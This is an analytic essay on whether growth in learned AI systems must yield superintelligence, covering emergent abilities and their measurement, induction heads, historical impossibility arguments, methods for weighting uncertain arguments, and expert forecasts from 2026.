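*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples, many of them tests on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models began to succeed at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models at 68 billion. Asking a model to write out its reasoning did not help with mathematical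 word problems until models reached around 100 billion parameters.

Results on the Word in Context test show that a model's failure may not reflect a structural limit. The test requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change.

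Wei and colleagues concluded that tasks models still failed at were "prime candidates for future emergence". BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, contained dozens of these tasks. But performance that stays at chance as models grow looks the same whether the ability is about to appear or never will, so later success at these tasks is far from certain.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

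Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, its score is about p^L. This is the formula that LeCun used to predict failure on long outputs. Here it shows how a steady improvement in p can look like a sudden success. For an answer of ten tokens:

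| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 85% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 82% | 0.2 |

Small tests make the effect worse. A model that gets each token right half the time will get all ten tokens of an answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so on a test with 100 questions it will most likely score zero.

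Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on how ability is measured, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

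The critique explains much of the evidence from arithmetic, but the larger model's ability is still real. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so someone who needs correct sums will find a model at the top of the table nearly useless and one at the bottom fairly helpful. The critique matters more for forecasting, since someone who tracked the accuracy per token could have predicted the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues also explicitly leave open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities.

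### Jumps that remain under a smooth metric

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some jumps remain under continuous metrics, for example in modular arithmetic. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for emergence. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models of increasing size would fall below their threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump.

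Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less. On eight datasets, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. On the exams, the probability the models assigned to the correct choice showed the same threshold, so scoring answers only as right or wrong can't fully explain it.

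But the threshold of 2.2 may not apply to another laboratory's models, because loss depends on which text developers use and how they divide it into tokens. Du and colleagues also found the threshold only after some models had crossed it. If all their models had stopped at a loss of 2.3, the data would not have shown that a threshold was near.

Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability, because training starts from random weights. Researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose gradually with model size. The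 two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 60 and 95 per cent at four successive model sizes. If many laboratories each trained one model at every size, about 10 per cent of them would first see the skill at the smallest size, 27 per cent at the second, 38 per cent at the third and 24 per cent at the largest. Each might report a sharp threshold, but at different sizes.

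Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in real language models. They made 80 versions of a 500-million-parameter model by randomly resetting its last attention layer and output layer, then trained each version further on news mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most versions never learned to answer in the required format. At 10 per cent only some did, and above 20 per cent all did. A model three times as large learned the format consistently at 10 per cent.

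### What changes inside the network

The metric critique is about test scores, so it doesn't apply to changes that researchers find by examining the network itself. The best-known example is the induction head. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which each decide separately which earlier positions matter. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe two heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern:

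1. The first head adds to each position information about the token before it.
2. The second head, the induction head, looks for a place where the preceding token matches the current one, and makes the token at that place a more likely prediction.

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the second head finds the "sat" that followed the earlier "cat" and predicts "sat" again. The method also works on random sequences of tokens, so the network hasn't just memorised common phrases.

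Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and within a short period. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve had a visible bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models took away much of the ability, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

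Later work suggests that induction heads can be a step towards something more complex. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 language models and found that the models' ability to learn a task from a few examples depended mainly on other heads, which encode what the task is. Many of these had started out as induction heads. If simple mechanisms regularly make complex ones easier to learn, that would support the view that growth keeps producing new abilities. But this is one example, and Yin and Steinhardt call their explanation of it speculation.

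*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a change of mechanism can cause a jump. The study covered models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned to continue a repeated sequence of digits, but some of the smaller ones never did. In the training run examined in detail, the probability of the correct digit stayed tiny for a long time, then rose sharply between two saved snapshots. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump was not an artefact of scoring.

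The researchers then took the snapshot from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from just after it. With this change, the earlier network could do most of what the later one could, so it had been lacking attention to the right parts of the input. The models were small and the tasks elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for more sophisticated abilities.

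### Many small jumps can make a smooth curve

Sudden changes inside a network are compatible with a smooth scaling law. One explanation, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed, is that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, some useful all the time and others very rarely. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out the derivation. Rank the skills from most to least used, and suppose that the k-th is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). If a model learns them in that order, then after n skills the avoidable part of its loss is proportional to the total frequency of all the skills it still lacks, which is roughly proportional to

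1/n^α.

With α = 1, a model that has learned 10 skills has about a tenth of the original avoidable loss, and one that has learned 100 has about a hundredth. The model may learn each skill suddenly, but each one changes the average loss so little that the loss curve looks smooth.

In this model, growth always produces new abilities because the derivation assumes an endless list of skills, all of which help to predict the training text. A smooth curve doesn't show whether the list includes the skills of a superintelligence, since the 1,000th skill could be proving theorems or spelling rare place names.

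### Predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers can predict some internal changes quite well. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a simple equation for when induction heads will form, based on how much text the model reads at a time and how many such texts are in each training step. The model's size doesn't affect the timing. The prediction was easier because researchers already knew what an induction head was, and they don't have that knowledge about an ability that no model has yet.

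Predicting scores on particular tasks is harder. In controlled experiments, accuracy often follows a simple curve as computation increases. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out that when an ability emerges suddenly, small and large models follow different formulas, so extrapolating from the small ones fails. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes reliable prediction of such scores as an unsolved problem. Training after pretraining adds uncertainty because it often brings out abilities that pretraining left hidden. As a result, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models with similar training computation can perform very differently.

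Examining the network may not give much warning either. In the networks that learned modular addition, a mechanism developed gradually before the ability suddenly appeared, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that internal and outward changes need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt.

These difficulties count against confident predictions either that a given ability will never appear or that it must. Someone who can't predict which abilities the next model will have doesn't have good grounds for either claim.

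### Growth without the new ability

Some experiments show that growth does not always bring a given ability. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, widening a single-layer model could not substitute for adding a second layer. However wide the researchers made them, single-layer models never learned to add numbers longer than those they had practised on, though they learned to add numbers of the practised lengths perfectly.

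A model can also lack an ability because it lacks the right training data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models picked the country that the training text mentioned more often, which would be France. This rule has some merit, since larger countries tend to be mentioned more. Later the models favoured whichever country came first or last in the question. Some of them learned to answer correctly only after that.

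Whether a model reached the final phase depended on how many relevant examples it had seen. When examples of correct comparisons made up 0.01 per cent of the data or less, the model kept relying on position for the rest of training. At 0.1 per cent it went through all three phases, and at 1 per cent it skipped the position-based phase. Chan and colleagues found the same three phases in OLMo-2, an open model with 32 billion parameters trained only on natural text, though not every phase appeared for every task and model size.

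The search for the right mechanism can also become too difficult. Baherwani and colleagues trained networks to predict rows of coloured cells in which each new cell depended only on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The networks learned this easily with short rows, but when the same rule was applied to rows of 512 cells, none made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the networks' attention towards the three relevant cells, they learned almost at once. The networks could therefore represent the solution, but training didn't find it without this help.

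Someone who holds that growth in learned systems must produce superintelligence could reply that real developers don't widen a one-layer network forever. If an ability fails to appear, they add layers, find better data or change the training method. This reply is reasonable and probably describes how most progress happens. But it replaces the original claim with the claim that people will keep finding ways to improve learned systems until they produce superintelligence. That claim depends on what developers will think of and pay for, and no scaling law implies it.

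### What a proof would need

Showing that changes of mechanism must continue to a superhuman level would require a theory that predicts which mechanisms will form in a given network trained on given data. We would have reason to trust such a theory if its predictions of which abilities will appear, and after how much training, were right more often than predictions made by extending trends. The equation for induction heads makes such predictions for one simple mechanism.

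The theory would also have to show that training rewards the superhuman ability. The formula for loss implies that an ideal predictor's loss would be only about 0.16 lower than Chinchilla's, and pretraining rewards only abilities that help close that gap. Some of these could be superhuman, as in Yudkowsky's example of factoring large numbers. But an ability that doesn't help predict any text would have to come from elsewhere, such as reinforcement learning with a verifier. And training would have to find the mechanism in a feasible number of steps, which it failed to do with rows of 512 cells.

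The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that learned systems can gain new abilities in a field with an excellent verifier, but they don't provide a theory that growth must produce such abilities. The proofs also can't be attributed to growth alone, because the systems relied on other training and many attempts.

### Did human intelligence come from a bigger brain?

Human evolution is the only known case of a lineage reaching general intelligence, and some researchers think growth was the main cause. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times her estimate for a chimpanzee and about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. Other mammals' brains scale differently. Rodents' neurons, for example, get larger as their number increases, so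 a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh around 35 kilograms.

In *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information they can process, and that language and understanding other people don't require a special new faculty. In an earlier experiment they ran with Stephen Ferrigno and others, macaques learned to arrange brackets in nested pairs, as in "( [ ] )", a pattern that many researchers had thought only humans could learn. The monkeys needed more training than young children did. Greater capacity could still lead to differences in kind, since a mind that can hold only five symbols at a time can't form a thought that needs six.

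Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli took the opposite view in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accepted that human and animal brains are biologically continuous but argued that their minds are not. An animal can learn that two cups look the same, but they thought only humans could see that two identical cups are related in the same way as two identical shoes, and reason systematically about such relations. They attributed animals' success on tests of this ability to simpler cues, such as how varied a display looks. The evidence has since become more mixed. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that crows passed such a test after training only on simpler matching tasks.

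Counting neurons can't settle this dispute, because a brain can grow by adding more of the same parts and begin to work differently as a result, as transformers do when induction heads form. Herculano-Houzel could therefore be right about the hardware and Penn and colleagues about the mind. Predictions about machines depend on whether growth alone changed how the mind worked, or whether the change also needed some new wiring that growth would not have supplied.

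Other large-brained animals cast doubt on the idea that growth alone is enough. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. Herculano-Houzel points out that nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and the elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as the human one. But in 2014 another group estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the 16 billion in the human cortex. Herculano-Houzel's estimates for whales are much lower. If the higher count is right, either the number of cortical neurons is the wrong measure of growth, or growth doesn't reliably produce human-like intelligence.

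Human brains also reached roughly their present size at least 100,000 years ago, but writing is only about 5,000 years old and algebra is younger still. Those abilities came from language, teaching and tools, without the brain growing further. This suggests that learned systems might also gain a good deal from better tools and from sharing what they learn, even if the networks stopped growing.

A single lineage can show that something is possible, but it is very weak evidence of how often it happens. Only a species that developed general intelligence can ask how it came about, so it will always find at least one success, however rare such successes are. The human case also provides no example of growth continuing beyond the human level.

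### Something new, or this in particular?

Even if growth always brings new abilities, it might not bring any particular one. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on adds a new number at every step but never includes 7. Similarly, a line of models could keep gaining new abilities forever without becoming better than the best humans at, say, judging which scientific questions are worth asking.

Models have often had abilities that their predecessors showed no sign of, so further surprises are likely. It would be odd if this pattern stopped at exactly the size of today's largest system. But predicting a specific ability requires evidence about that ability, such as partial success in current models, training that rewards it, or a known mechanism that could develop into it.

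## How much weight structural arguments deserve in a forecast

A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give a structural argument that looks convincing but might be wrong. One guide is how earlier arguments of this kind fared. Between 1960 and 1988, several well-known researchers argued that machines or neural networks could not do certain things, and enough time has passed to check their claims.

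### A box in a pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) argued that, without human help, machines could not translate as well as qualified people. In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know this pen is a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Grammar and neighbouring words don't supply that knowledge. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could find the right meaning, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

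When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts, since anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. He granted that a machine might make such inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed how. He also warned against being impressed by partial success. A program might cut the possible readings of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80, but resolving the four words still in doubt could take far more work than resolving all the others.

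Bar-Hillel's example showed that good translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world, which is still true. His inference that machines could not have this knowledge was a forecast, which he at first limited to "the foreseeable future". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a growing minority who felt quite certain that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified translators.

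The first forecast held up for decades, but the second has fared badly. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that a neural network matched human translators on Chinese news, although in another study that year professional translators still preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents. Current language models correctly interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's famous sentence. They have surely read that sentence, but they also cope with new ones of the same type. They picked up the knowledge this requires from statistical patterns in text, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) had devoted a section to criticising "the Overestimation of Statistics".

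### A theorem about perceptrons

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied an early type of learning machine called the perceptron. It has a set of detectors, each responding to some of the points in an image, and one output unit that adds up their weighted signals. The output is yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights but not the detectors.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't tell whether the number of black points is odd unless at least one detector looks at every point. The smallest case has two points, x₁ and x₂, which equal 1 if black and 0 if white, and a detector for each. The machine answers yes when

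w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t.

The machine must answer yes if only one point is black, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. It must answer no if neither is black, so t can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the machine wrongly answers yes when both points are black, no matter how it is trained.

The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to a network with an extra layer. One unit in that layer can respond when at least one point is black and another when both are, and the output unit subtracts the second response from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute more, but they doubted that the virtues of perceptrons, such as their simple learning rule, would carry over. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension would be "sterile", and they invited others to test it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams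 showed that backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, could train networks with several layers. Developers still use it to train language models. The forecast depended on an unproved opinion about learnability, which the theorem about expressive power did not cover.

### Two tests of systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument about "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" was a claim about explanation, not a theorem. They accepted that someone could train a network to understand both sentences, but someone could just as easily train it to understand only one, so the architecture would not explain why understanding one goes with understanding the other. If a network did guarantee both, they thought it would simply be a way of building a symbol system. Their argument still suggested a prediction, that networks trained on examples would fail to recombine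 what they had learned.

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Networks trained on a random 80 per cent of about 20,000 commands got more than 99 per cent of the rest right. But when networks had seen "jump" only on its own, and other verbs in many combinations, they got only about 1 per cent of the combinations with "jump" right.

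Lake and Baroni overcame that failure themselves in 2023. They used meta-learning, training a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. It got more than 99 per cent of the "jump" commands right. On a separate test with nonsense words, it did about as well as people, who gave the expected answer roughly 80 per cent of the time. It still failed when the correct output was longer than any in its training.

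A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the transformer learned to act as a symbol system from tasks that researchers generated with symbolic rules. That may be right, but if so, training can turn a network into a symbol system, and their argument would set no limit on what networks can do.

In each of these cases the limit was real for the systems of the time, and researchers got past it by changing something the sceptics had assumed was fixed: how machines acquire knowledge, how many layers they have, or how people train them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis failed differently, because its premise was false.

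### Impossibility claims that held up

Three failures are not a fair sample, because people enjoy retelling the story of an expert who wrongly said "never", while correct claims of impossibility end up in textbooks, where they no longer look like forecasts. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines and supposed methods for trisecting any angle or squaring the circle. Later work showed that the Academy was right about all three. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that ruler and compass can't trisect every angle, physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that ruler and compass can't square the circle.

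These claims had the advantage of an invariant, something that no permitted step can change. No gear, magnet or pulley creates energy, so no arrangement of them does either, and an inventor can't escape by adding parts. In geometry, each step with ruler and compass can introduce square roots but nothing worse. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees requires the length cos 20°, which is a solution of

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0,

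and no combination of whole numbers, ordinary arithmetic and square roots gives that length. Even this result depends on the tools. Archimedes could trisect any angle with a compass and a ruler that had two marks on it.

A proof against superintelligence in learned systems, comparable to the one against perpetual motion, would need a quantity that training, verifiers, tools and experiments can't raise above some level, and a reason why superintelligence requires more of it. Two known limits come close. No combination of programs can solve the halting problem, but humans apparently can't either. Processing can't add information about the world, but a system can get more by running experiments. Perpetual motion also had no precedent in nature, while the human brain is a physical system that already has general intelligence.

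Optimists have a poor record too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The failure of some impossibility arguments is therefore no reason to trust confident predictions of success.

### Machines larger than people

One way to test an argument without waiting decades is to apply the same reasoning to a case where everyone knows the answer. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published on 1 April, offer seven parody proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Most have recognisable counterparts in debates about AI:

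| Why no machine can be larger than a human | Counterpart about intelligence |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands how a human body grows | Nobody can fully model a human brain |
| Height, weight and volume differ, so "human-level largeness" means nothing | Abilities differ, so "human-level intelligence" means nothing |
| People can stand on one another's shoulders, so they are already universally large | People can use paper and computers, so they are already universal thinkers |
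| A human and a machine together are always larger than the machine alone | People working with AI will always outperform AI alone |
| A machine can't be "larger than life" | A machine can't truly understand |

Another proof is that belief in large machines comes from an evolved fear of large rivals and is therefore false. The last proof combines quantum mechanics with Gödel's theorem and several lines of irrelevant equations.

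Cranes are larger than people, so all seven arguments about size are flawed. Anyone who relies on one of the corresponding arguments about intelligence has to explain why the reasoning works for intelligence when it fails for size. For the first row, Landgrebe and Smith have to explain why building something more capable than a brain requires a model of the brain, when building a crane requires no theory of how children grow.

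An argument can pass this test and still be unsound, though some arguments pass for good reasons. A machine that can only make statues as tall as the average person it has measured will never make a giant. Similarly, the claim that an imitator stays near the level of the people it imitates is partly true, but only for systems that only imitate.

### Discounting an argument that may be flawed

A forecaster who can't find the flaw in an impossibility argument still shouldn't treat the conclusion as certain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for reports on catastrophic risks. Such a report gives the probability of a disaster if the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

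P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the report concludes that the event is impossible, the probability is zero if the argument is sound, but the overall probability can still be well above zero.

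The same rule works for superintelligence. Suppose someone would put the chance of superintelligence by some date at 60 per cent if a certain impossibility argument were unsound, and thinks it 30 per cent likely to be sound. The forecast should be

0 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42,

or 42 per cent. If the argument were 5 per cent likely to be sound, the forecast would be 57 per cent, and at 90 per cent it would be 6 per cent. The rule also applies to arguments that superintelligence must come. One that was 30 per cent likely to be sound would raise the forecast from 60 to 72 per cent. In both cases, a refutation returns the forecast to 60 per cent and no further.

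Estimating P(A) is the hard part. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting it into the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. They cite evidence that even calculations go wrong surprisingly often. For example, about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

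The mathematics is usually the most reliable part of a structural argument about AI. Suppose an argument uses a circuit lower bound whose proof is 99 per cent likely to be correct and assumes a conjecture that is 90 per cent likely to be true. Suppose also that the bound has only a 20 per cent chance of covering AI systems as people use them and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance of excluding something superintelligence needs. The argument is then about 3.6 per cent likely to be sound, and it lowers a 60 per cent forecast of superintelligence to about 58 per cent. If someone proved the conjecture and a computer checked every line, the chance that the argument is sound would rise to 4 per cent, and the forecast would hardly change. These numbers are only illustrative, but a forecaster will probably learn more by examining what the theorem covers and excludes than by checking the mathematics.

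### Many arguments, one premise

Critics of superintelligence often present several arguments at once, as Sophia and Bakshi do. Garfinkel and colleagues mock this habit by concluding that their own seven arguments together form "an insurmountable barrier". But a second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose a forecaster has five impossibility arguments, each 30 per cent likely to be sound. If they are fully independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, and a 60 per cent forecast of superintelligence falls to about 10 per cent. Now suppose all five depend on one shared premise that is 40 per cent likely to be true, and each also has a premise of its own that is 75 per cent likely. Each argument is still 30 per cent likely to be sound (0.4 × 0.75), but the shared premise has a 60 per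 cent chance of being false, in which case all five fail. The forecast therefore falls only to about 36 per cent, and adding more arguments of this type would barely lower it further.

The main arguments against learned systems share premises, though they look different. The limits on a single pass through a transformer, LeCun's calculation about accumulating errors and the claim that models can't exceed their human data all become much weaker if the system can write out intermediate work, check it against something reliable and try again. Someone who thinks real systems can do this effectively should discount all three together.

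### Ruling out one method

Many prominent sceptics make a narrower claim than that superintelligence in learned systems is impossible. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He thinks many key innovations are missing, and he dismisses the idea that the models will find them as a story futurists have told since Good's 1965 paper. But he also stresses that "AI is not the same thing as LLMs" and gives game-playing programs, protein research and self-driving cars as examples. Such systems often depend on learning too, so an argument against language models doesn't apply to much of the class of learned systems.

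François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has long held that scaling language models gives them more skills without making them efficient at acquiring new ones. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea to pursue a different method, which combines neural networks with a search for short programs. Learning would still play a large part in it. Respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were also judging a method when 76 per cent of them said they thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

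A structural argument against all learned systems should lower a forecast more than an equally credible argument against scaled-up language models alone. Suppose a 60 per cent forecast of superintelligence consists of a 40 per cent chance that scaled-up language models achieve it by the chosen date and, if they don't, a one-in-three chance that some other learned system does. A sound argument against scaling language models would lower the forecast to about 33 per cent, and a sound argument against all learned systems would lower it to zero. If each argument is only 30 per cent likely to be sound, the first lowers the forecast to 52 per cent and the second to 42 per cent.

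Developers can also change methods without announcing it, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 already depended on more than scale. So Newport could be right that scaling alone is not enough, and the companies he criticises could still succeed.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He was impressed by the speed of progress in mathematics and by signs that AI is already accelerating AI research. METR, for instance, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. Anthropic reported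 that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

Patel concedes that AI systems are much better at solving stated problems than at finding important new ones. But he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because laboratories mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model more capable, and they can measure that. This is plausible for training efficiency but less so for deciding what to measure, since models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Patel (2026) still argues, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

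Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep improving its own software by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil puts the chance of this producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects a delay because he is uncertain how quickly returns diminish, and his forecast doesn't rely on a ceiling on learned systems.

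The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

These views come from a few people who follow the subject closely, and those who expect dramatic change are more likely to appear on such podcasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a wider group in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel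 would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying these by 80 per cent gives rough overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave similar answers.

The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, and one of its shorter-term forecasts was nearly met while the survey was still open. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

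Errors in this direction have been common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved one less than two years after the survey. Todd had predicted a score of 32 per cent on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 per cent by September. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate in a group where half already expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment so far.

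Repeated forecasts that were too slow are a good reason to move expected dates earlier. They are weaker evidence about a distant ceiling, since progress could be fast up to the limit. But the survey does indicate how much probability experts leave for a ceiling. The median expert's remaining 20 per cent has to cover any structural limit along with every other way AGI might fail to appear by 2100, including war, regulation, high costs and disagreement within the panel. The panel was not asked about a ceiling between AGI and superintelligence, so that figure would not reflect one.
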